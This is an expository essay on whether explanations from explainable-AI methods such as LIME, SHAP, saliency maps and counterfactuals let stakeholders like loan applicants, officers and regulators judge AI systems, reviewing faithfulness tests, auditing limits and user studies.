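# Whether Stakeholders Can Evaluate AI Systems Themselves

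## What it means to evaluate an AI system, and who is expected to do it

Evaluating an AI system means judging whether a particular output is right, or whether the system as a whole is fit for how people use it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on making such systems understandable to people. Much of its literature assumes that a system's stakeholders (anyone with a stake in it, from the developer to a member of the public) could evaluate it themselves if someone explained it to them suitably. Whether they can depends on the explanations and on what people manage to do with them.

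A bank uses a program that takes in a loan applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a number for the risk that she will not repay. One applicant's score is 0.794, which is high, and a loan officer refuses the loan. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses a case like this to show how much people's needs for information about the same system differ. The applicant wants to know whether the bank had her facts right and whether its reasons were legitimate. The loan officer must decide whether the score is right about this applicant or should be overridden. The bank's managers must decide whether to use the program at all. A regulator needs to know whether the program treats, for example, a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. If it does, the developer has to find which part of the calculation is responsible and change it.

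Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort stakeholders into five classes, all present in the loan case: affected parties (the applicant), users (the loan officer), deployers (the managers who brought the program in), regulators and developers. Zednik takes a scheme of six roles from Tomsett and colleagues, which also includes the earlier borrowers whose records the program learned from.

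A person's role is only a rough guide to what they know, though. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) distinguishes formal knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, from skill with tools and from personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience. An applicant may know no statistics but still know better than anyone at the bank that the income on file is two years old.

### Black boxes, explanations and interpretable models

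Researchers call a trained model a black box because of how it is made. Developers choose the model's general form, the procedure by which it learns and the data it learns from, but training sets the values of its parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Developers can usually read every parameter, but the parameters interact, so it is almost impossible to look at one and predict how changing it would affect an applicant's score.

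Opacity is also relative to a person. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know every element of it that matters for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on which of four questions the person is asking. The first is *what* the system does. The answer is a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and the teller who types in the data needs little more than that. The second is *why* the system does this. The answer lies outside the computer, in some regularity *f′* between people's circumstances and their repayment of loans, which *f* tracks. The loan officer, the applicant and the regulator all need this answer. The other two, *how* the program gets from input to output and *where* in the hardware it does so, are mostly questions for developers.

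The words "explainable" and "interpretable" have no settled meaning, and some writers use them interchangeably. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper with 49 authors, offers working definitions. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is one whose decision process developers and subject experts can follow directly. Explainable AI, in the paper's narrow sense, leaves a black-box model unchanged and adds a simpler account of its behaviour after training, such as a ranking of the inputs that most influenced its output. This account is called a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model computes.

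These definitions come from critics of the field and already contain part of their criticism, since Afroogh and colleagues would reclassify a model as interpretable if its post-hoc explanation were completely faithful. The definition of an interpretable model also mentions developers and subject experts but not the loan applicant.

### The assumption

The assumption is that for each key stakeholder, and for each thing that stakeholder needs to judge about a system, some explanation would enable them to judge it. Self-evaluation here means the stakeholder's own assessment, made from information that someone has supplied. The explanations can differ from person to person, so the assumption can hold even though most applicants cannot follow a neural network. It is still a stronger claim than that people like explanations or learn something from them.

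The hope that stakeholders can evaluate AI systems themselves predates current AI. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne et al., 2018) describes the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which followed explicit rules and could print a trace of their reasoning. Developers found the traces hard to interpret, and end users found them largely unintelligible, because the steps did not resemble how human experts reason.

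The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) revived the project on a large scale in 2017. According to its web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams developed explanation methods and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described the intended user as an end user who depends on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who must choose which of its recommendations to pursue. Their diagram of the finished product shows a user who has received an explanation and now thinks "I know when to trust you" and "I know why you erred". This user is evaluating the system without being a machine-learning specialist.

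Zednik holds that opacity prevents every kind of stakeholder from doing what their role requires, and that transparency is the remedy. (Some philosophers disagree, he notes, and think that only developers are stuck without it. His reply is that they overlook how varied the other stakeholders are.)

Langer and colleagues give the most explicit version. They reviewed more than 100 publications and listed 29 things that stakeholders want from AI systems, including fairness, safety and usability. Each has two facets. The substantial facet of fairness is satisfied when the system is fair, and the epistemic facet is satisfied when the stakeholder can know or assess whether it is. Explanations mainly serve the epistemic facet. A regulator who understands the loan program may discover that it discriminates, but it will keep discriminating until somebody changes it. In their model, an explanation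 produces understanding, and with enough understanding stakeholders "will be able to assess" whether the system has the properties they want.

For fairness, the review by Langer and colleagues lists 31 sources that assert a benefit from explainability without investigating it and three that report some empirical result. For verification, which they define as being able to evaluate whether the system does what it is supposed to do, the review lists 13 sources, none of them empirical studies. They attribute the desire for verification only to developers, which seems inconsistent with a model in which everyone gains the ability to assess.

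*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) still presents explainability as something that must serve data scientists, business owners, regulators, end users and advocacy groups. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day meeting of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. The participants' definitions of explainability amounted to tools that let a stakeholder understand a model's outcomes and, when necessary, contest them. The organisers concluded, however, that in practice the existing techniques mostly help developers debug their models and seldom reach anyone outside.

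### What counts as evaluating

The loan officer performs output-level evaluation when she judges whether one answer is right. The bank's managers need to judge whether the program is fit for its use, which is system-level evaluation. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, because a good program will sometimes be wrong about an applicant and an unfit one can produce a long run of correct answers. Zednik retells the (probably apocryphal) story of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs, but only because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud.

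Discrimination is hard to see from a single case because an applicant who receives a perfect explanation of her own refusal still does not know how the program treated everyone else. Preece and colleagues apply to AI a similar distinction from engineering, between building the system right and building the right system. They suggest that users care more about the second, which concerns the system as a whole.

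Evaluative capacity is the ability to tell good outputs or systems from bad ones better than one could without the explanation. Suppose the program scores 100 applicants and gets 80 of them right. Without explanations, the loan officer overrides 10 of the 20 wrong scores and, by mistake, 10 of the 80 right ones, so the bank makes 80 correct decisions. If she overrides 15 of the wrong scores and only 5 of the right ones after getting explanations, the total rises to 90. The explanations have given her evaluative capacity, and she has moved towards appropriate reliance (accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong). If she instead finds the explanations so convincing that she overrides nothing, the total is still 80 and all 20 errors go through. She has then moved into overreliance (accepting advice when it is wrong), though she might feel as well informed as in the first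 case.

Users' satisfaction and trust are poor measures of their judgement. The DARPA scheme that Gunning and Aha describe separately measures whether users like an explanation, whether they have an accurate picture of the system, whether they perform their task better and whether they trust the system when they should. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek summarised the programme's user studies, which had about 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

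Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which had no useful content, about as much as genuine ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites van der Waa and colleagues' finding that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Expertise probably matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Better judgement can also lower trust. Langer and colleagues point out that someone who learns where a system tends to fail has good reason to trust it less.

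### Five conditions for self-evaluation

Five things must be true for an explanation to let the applicant, or anyone else, evaluate a system and do something about it.

1. **Access to information.** The applicant has to know that a program scored her at all; one policymaker at the workshop held by Bhatt and colleagues remarked that most people do not know when they are interacting with AI.
2. **Truth.** If the bank's letter blames her income when the score in fact turned on her address, she will contest the wrong thing.
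3. **Comprehension.** A loan officer who does not know that 0.794 means high risk can do nothing with the number, however accurate it is.
4. **Better judgement.** In one DARPA study that Turek reports, radiologists who saw explanations for scans of possible collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's verdict more effectively than they could predict the condition itself.
5. **Power to act.** An official who checks farmers' compliance with the help of a model, and who sees that it is wrong about one farmer, gains little if the official cannot override it.

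The fifth condition is not strictly necessary for judging well, since a person can be right about a system and unable to do anything about it. It belongs here because advocates of explanation usually promise some control as well. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), for instance, goes in a single sentence from systems that provide information about how they are built to people who check the decisions and act to get better outcomes for themselves. Conditions two to four must all hold for that information to lead to those actions.

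Meeting one condition does little to ensure that the next is met. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes this point about the second and third conditions, noting that an explanation can be meaningful to its reader but unfaithful to the model or factually false. Testing whether people understand an explanation therefore does not establish whether it is true.

Sometimes all the conditions hold, or nearly do. Jessica Newman describes such a case in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam results partly by their schools' past performance, which favoured rich schools. They judged it unfair and protested in cities around the country. They needed no training in statistics because the rule was simple, the account of it was true, and the objectionable feature was visible in the rule itself. They were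 also judging the system as a whole. It is harder to find such a feature in a loan program with thousands of interacting parameters.

### Delegated evaluation

The other route is delegated evaluation, in which experts assess the system and everyone else relies on their verdict. Newman leans this way in the Brookings commentary, arguing that nobody should expect users to determine whether a system's process is good enough, and calling for independent audits. Afroogh and colleagues go further and would have communities of experts test and certify systems by their performance instead of explaining them to end users. Their proposal rests on the philosophical claim that people can reasonably rely on a system without understanding it. Such delegation is ordinary in other areas of life. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) observes that an elderly person with a robot at home needs to know less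 about how it works than the agency that certifies such robots, presumably in part because of the agency's work. The two routes can also be combined, as when a loan officer checks individual scores from a program that an auditor has already examined. Under delegation, the refused applicant no longer has to judge the program herself, but she does need some way to tell whether she can trust the auditor.

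## Whether an explanation tells the truth about the system

The refused loan applicant can judge the bank's program herself only if the reasons she receives are the ones that produced her score, whether or not they are good reasons. If the program lowers her score because of her address, a faithful explanation will include the address, even if where she lives is unrelated to whether she will repay.

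Each post-hoc method produces explanations through its own calculation rather than extracting reasons directly from the model. Most doubts about whether the explanations are true come from the details of these calculations.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces a complicated model with a simple one that only has to hold near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, using nothing but inputs and outputs. For the applicant, it would go like this:

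1. Make a large number of variants of her application, each with some details changed.
2. Run the bank's program on every variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the more it resembles her real application.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a sum in which a few inputs each have a coefficient.
5. Present those coefficients as the explanation.

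In symbols, the explanation of case $x$ is

$$\hat{g}_x = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \Bigl[\,\sum_{z} w_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)\Bigr]$$

where $f$ is the program, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, each $z$ is one of the variants, and $w_x(z)$ is the weight that $z$ gets for being close to $x$. The sum measures how unfaithful $g$ is near $x$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any $g$ with more than ten inputs.

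Someone has to choose which variants count as near, and that choice can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the program gives a risk of 0.8 to everyone who earns less than £45,000 and 0.3 to everyone else, and the applicant earns £30,000. If LIME gives real weight only to variants within £5,000 of her income, they all score 0.8, so income gets a coefficient of about zero and seems not to matter. With a much wider neighbourhood, income becomes the main reason. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the program is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful simple model of it. They suggest estimating how well $g$ fits and telling the user.

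### Shapley values

Another family of methods treats the inputs as members of a team and divides the credit for the output among them. The division comes from Shapley values, a concept in game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a widely used method called SHAP. The credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

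Here $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values. The bracket is how much the output changes when input $i$ also gets its real value. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$, so the formula averages this change over all orderings.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit among a model's inputs that has three properties they consider desirable. The credits add up to the output (measured from a starting value), a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But they assume in the proof that there is some way to treat inputs as missing. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the user has to fill them in, either with fixed baseline values or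 with an average over other people's data.

A small example shows how much these numbers leave out. Two models each use two inputs, such as a steady job and a clean payment record, and each input is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. One model returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. The other returns the average of the inputs. The case to explain is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

| Inputs | "Both must be 1" | "Average of the two" |
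|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley credits at (1,1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the "both" model, the job adds 0 to the output if it is included first and 1 if it is included second, which averages to 0.5. In the averaging model, it adds 0.5 in either order. By symmetry, the payment record gets the same credit as the job in each model, so the two explanations are identical. But if the applicant loses her job, the output drops to 0 in the "both" model and to 0.5 in the averaging model.

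Credits of 0.5 and 0.5 do imply that the model gives the same output at (1,0) as at (0,1), so losing the job would change the output as much as losing the clean record. But the credits are consistent with a change of any size. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0,1), the job gets all the credit for the "both" model's output at (1,1).

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They start with every model the recipient considers possible and rule out those inconsistent with the output and the explanation. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the number of ways the model could treat a random sample of other cases. SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size. Gradients (the model's slopes at the case in question) are uninformative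 when the model could be any differentiable function, because a function with a known slope at one point can still bend everywhere else. No finite number of additional explanations helps.

The same methods become informative if the recipient already knows that the model is simple or smooth, for example that its trees are shallow. In the two-input example, someone who knows that the model is a weighted sum can conclude from the credits that both weights are 0.5 and work out every other output. These results concern what the recipient can rule out. A real credit model is probably much less erratic than the most erratic tree that fits the explanation, but the applicant would have to learn that from another source.

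### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered. The basic version computes the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network.

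Saliency maps often look convincing because they trace the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they depend on the model at all. One test replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them, which memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

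Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM, because the maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of the bird was still visible, so a person looking at the picture could easily have missed the difference. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model.

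According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), one group later disputed the tests, arguing that the outcome depends on the choice of images, and guided backpropagation passed a reformulated version that used images combining several objects or parts of objects. But passing only shows that a map responds to the model in some way. A map also shows where the important pixels are, but not how the network uses them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same.

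### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation avoids the question of credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because she earned £30,000 and that she would have got it with £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered case $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ and is otherwise as close as possible to the real case $x$:

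$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pushes the output towards the target, and $d$ measures the distance from the real case. Raising $\lambda$ gives more weight to reaching the target.

Anyone who can run the program can check a counterfactual by entering the altered case, which is an advantage over a list of credits. In the step-shaped example above, the counterfactual would correctly point to £45,000, while a narrow LIME explanation would give income no weight. But many counterfactuals are true, and $d$ determines which one the applicant gets. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. With one distance, she would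 have had an average prediction if her grade average had been 1.5 and her exam score 38.4. With another, she would have had one if her exam score had been 34 and her grade average unchanged.

Race appeared in the counterfactuals for Black students but not in those for white students, although the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

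### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers who have the model in front of them can test an explanation directly, but they have to choose a test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common ones. Infidelity takes the credits as predictions of what will happen when the inputs change by an amount $I$, and averages the squared error:

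$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Infidelity can distinguish the two small models. With credits of 0.5 and 0.5, setting one input to 0 should lower the output by 0.5. This is exactly what happens in the averaging model, but the output of the "both" model falls by 1, giving a squared error of 0.25. If the tester only sets both inputs to 0 together, the error is zero for both models.

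The other two tests apply to explanations that pick out a few inputs as important. Sufficiency tests whether the output stays the same when only those inputs remain, and comprehensiveness tests whether it changes greatly when they are removed. For example, a third model returns 1 if either input is 1, and an explanation of its output at (1,1) names only the job. The job alone is enough to give 1, so sufficiency is perfect. Removing the job changes nothing, because the payment record is still there, so comprehensiveness is as bad as it can be. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

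Some tests are also too easy. One way to score an explanation is to check whether the credits add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to have this property pass trivially. Shapley values pass the test for both of the small models.

Shanklin and colleagues think the measures disagree because "accurately represents the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. They think the explanation's purpose settles these choices. In the United States, a lender who refuses someone credit must send a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, which used a variant of Shapley values, and found that the form and legal purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices and left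 others unresolved. So there can be a right test for a particular use, but an auditor who reports only that an explanation is "faithful" has left out most of what the applicant would need to know.

Removing inputs can also produce cases unlike anything the model met in training, such as a sentence with half its words missing, and its behaviour there may reveal little about normal use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires both that the credits predict what happens when someone intervenes on the inputs and that the model has been trained on that type of intervention.

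Recent tests of this kind give mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In the part of the test that used a linear classifier, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of a feature's effect and close to zero with its direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, found that no attribution method was best in all conditions, and warns against choosing one by reputation.

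### Checking explanations from the outside

The applicant cannot run any of these tests because she does not have the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can also influence what an explanation shows, for instance by sending one true counterfactual and withholding another. Perhaps many applicants could pool their letters and check whether the explanations match the decisions.

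Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters that would take. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule meant to match the model within that region, such as "people with incomes between £28,000 and £32,000 who moved in the past year are refused". An auditor receives the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and must estimate how often the rules fail to match the model within their own regions.

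To check the applicant's rule, the auditor needs decisions about other people in her region. If the region covers one person in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain nobody else from it, and the auditor couldn't tell a made-up rule from a true one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use "locality", $\lambda$, to mean the share of the population in the smallest region. They prove that for any auditing method, there are models and explanations for which the number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. They also describe a method that needs close to that number, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

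Regions tend to be tiny when a model has many inputs. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in a second class. The boundaries between classes are curved, so a straight-line rule is accurate only in a very small area. With $d$ inputs, any such rule for a point on the outer sphere either fails on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That limit is about one person in 20,000 for ten inputs and one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

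The result does not cover Shapley values, which do not come with a region, and explanations that use simple rules can be auditable when the data are a table with few columns. Matching the model locally is only a minimum requirement, and an explanation that meets it can still mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users' groups cannot guarantee that explanations are true and that an auditor needs more access to the model. With that access, an auditor could tell the two small models apart by entering (1,0) once.

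### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin recommends using models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes, at least for high-stakes decisions. One of her example models predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises the share of errors plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. No separate explanation is necessary, because the model makes its predictions by applying the rules that people read.

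On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The extra inputs create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation begins with the claim that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, one could use it and discard the black box. So it must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the person reading it can't know whether her case is one of them. This argument is convincing for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It is weaker for a counterfactual, which can leave out nearly everything about the model and still be entirely true of one applicant.

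I think Rudin's better argument is that a stand-in model could match all of a program's outputs and still misrepresent how the program works. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a program that never receives it. Rudin believes that ProPublica journalists mistook the stand-in's inputs for the program's when they fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Similarly, the loan applicant's letter might name an input that is only correlated with the one the program used.

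Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate where the data consist of meaningful columns, as in lending. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Seeing what the models were doing helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did. She concedes that good interpretable models take expertise and heavy computation to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. She suggests forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes uses where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is.

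The case is much less settled for images and language. Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible without losing accuracy, but nobody has a short list of rules that translates a document. Interpretable models also guarantee only that an explanation is true, and people can still misread it. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite research in which a drawing of a decision tree misled people into picking the question at the top as the most important.

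### Fleisher's defence of idealised explanations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalisation objection. As he reconstructs it, the objection is that the explaining model computes something different from the black box and matches it imperfectly, so its explanations probably give no significant understanding. He accepts both defects but denies that the conclusion follows, because much of science would fail the same test.

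The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. A more accurate equation accounts for their interactions, yet students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and finds three benefits of them in LIME. First, a weighted sum is simple enough to grasp. Second, setting an input's weight to zero flags it as making no important difference to this case. Third, considering only small changes focuses the explanation on what an applicant could realistically change, though it ignores inputs that would matter if they changed a lot.

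Developers learn true things about their systems from explanations. The explanation method LIME, for example, showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues describe another classifier, which sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation gave high weights to words from the message headers, such as "Posting". The training data confirmed the problem, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were about atheism.

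The need for that check against the data also makes the comparison with science fit the applicant's case less well. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down because they have tested it, and Fleisher mentions its well-understood limits as part of what makes it useful. He says we should judge explanation methods by the same standards as scientific models, and he admits that many current uses may not meet them, since LIME and SHAP can rank different inputs as the most important for the same decision. He claims only that post-hoc explanations can in principle give real understanding. He also holds that when a bank owes someone its reasons, it must give the ones that drove the decision.

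So Fleisher's defence works best for people who can experiment on the model, and it gives the applicant little reason to believe her letter. Günther and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: sending information about the model's stability along with the explanation. A bank that did this would tell the applicant over what range of incomes, and for what changes in her other details, its stated reason still holds.

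## Whether people can predict a system and find its faults from explanations

To decide whether to use the loan program, the bank's managers need to know how it treats applicants in general. Suppose they receive true explanations for a sample of its scores. Researchers have tested whether people in roughly this position learn anything about the system, either by asking them to predict its outputs on new cases or by giving them a faulty system and seeing whether they notice the fault. Most of the best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used linear regressions, decision trees and fairly small neural networks.

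### Predicting the model's outputs

A model is simulatable if a person can predict what it will do on new inputs. Good predictions alone don't show that an explanation helped, because a sensible guess about who will repay a loan will often match the program's output anyway. The usual measure is therefore the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Each $A$ is the share of the model's outputs that the person predicts correctly, one measured with explanations and the other without. If a manager correctly predicts 65 of a model's 100 loan decisions after seeing plain examples, and 75 after seeing the same examples with explanations, the gain is 10 percentage points. The manager has to predict the model's mistakes too, so knowing which applicants will repay is not enough.

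Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first tests to isolate this gain. Some earlier studies had asked people to predict the output for the same case the explanation described, which is too easy because a LIME explanation normally includes the model's predicted probability. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new cases. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the outputs for the new cases again. The model gets half of the cases in this test wrong, so a person who always gives the true answer scores only 50%. In the counterfactual test, participants see a case and the model's output and predict the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

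The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census records.

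Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tried four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. A prototype is a similar example that the model uses for comparison. A decision-boundary explanation lists small edits that would eventually flip the output, and the composite combines all four. These were the gains in percentage points:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
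|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

The first two columns split the predictions by type of data, and the last two split the same predictions by type of test. Only LIME's gain on census records and the prototype's gain in counterfactual tests are statistically significant. The margins of error are mostly eight to eleven points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It could also have found a benefit that isn't there, because about one of twenty comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no method worked.

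One of the failures shows what the explanations left out. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", the output changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing an explanation. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", which doesn't indicate what happens when that word is removed. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, next to a baseline of 0.91, so a reader had no reason to expect that changing three of those words would change the output.

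Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people who rated an explanation highly then predicted the system's output better. The composite explanation was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve people's predictions.

Forgetting may explain some of the poor results. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some complained that they had forgotten what they learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated between learning and testing to address this problem. It also describes an older study of a model that answered questions about pictures, in which highlighting parts of the picture did not help people predict the model's answers.

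### A model simple enough to read

Another way to make a model predictable is to make it simple, as Rudin recommends. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on 3,800 people recruited online, in four experiments whose hypotheses they registered in advance. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Its simplest version was

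$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

A second version used six more facts about each apartment, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and was about equally accurate. Some participants saw the coefficients of one version, and others saw no coefficients. Everyone saw all eight facts and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

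The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that was given no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model best. People who saw the eight-input formula predicted it worse than the other three groups taken together, two of which had seen no coefficients. Showing people the formula therefore made the model easier to predict only when the formula had two inputs.

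The formula is obviously weak in one respect, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not.

The invented apartment has no sale price to check estimates against, but the experiment also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-input model overpriced by $541,000. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. Among people with a model, those who saw its coefficients were less accurate than those who didn't.

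A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results. The results differed in a third experiment, in which about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before seeing the model. Those who were then shown its coefficients corrected its overestimates about as much as those who weren't.

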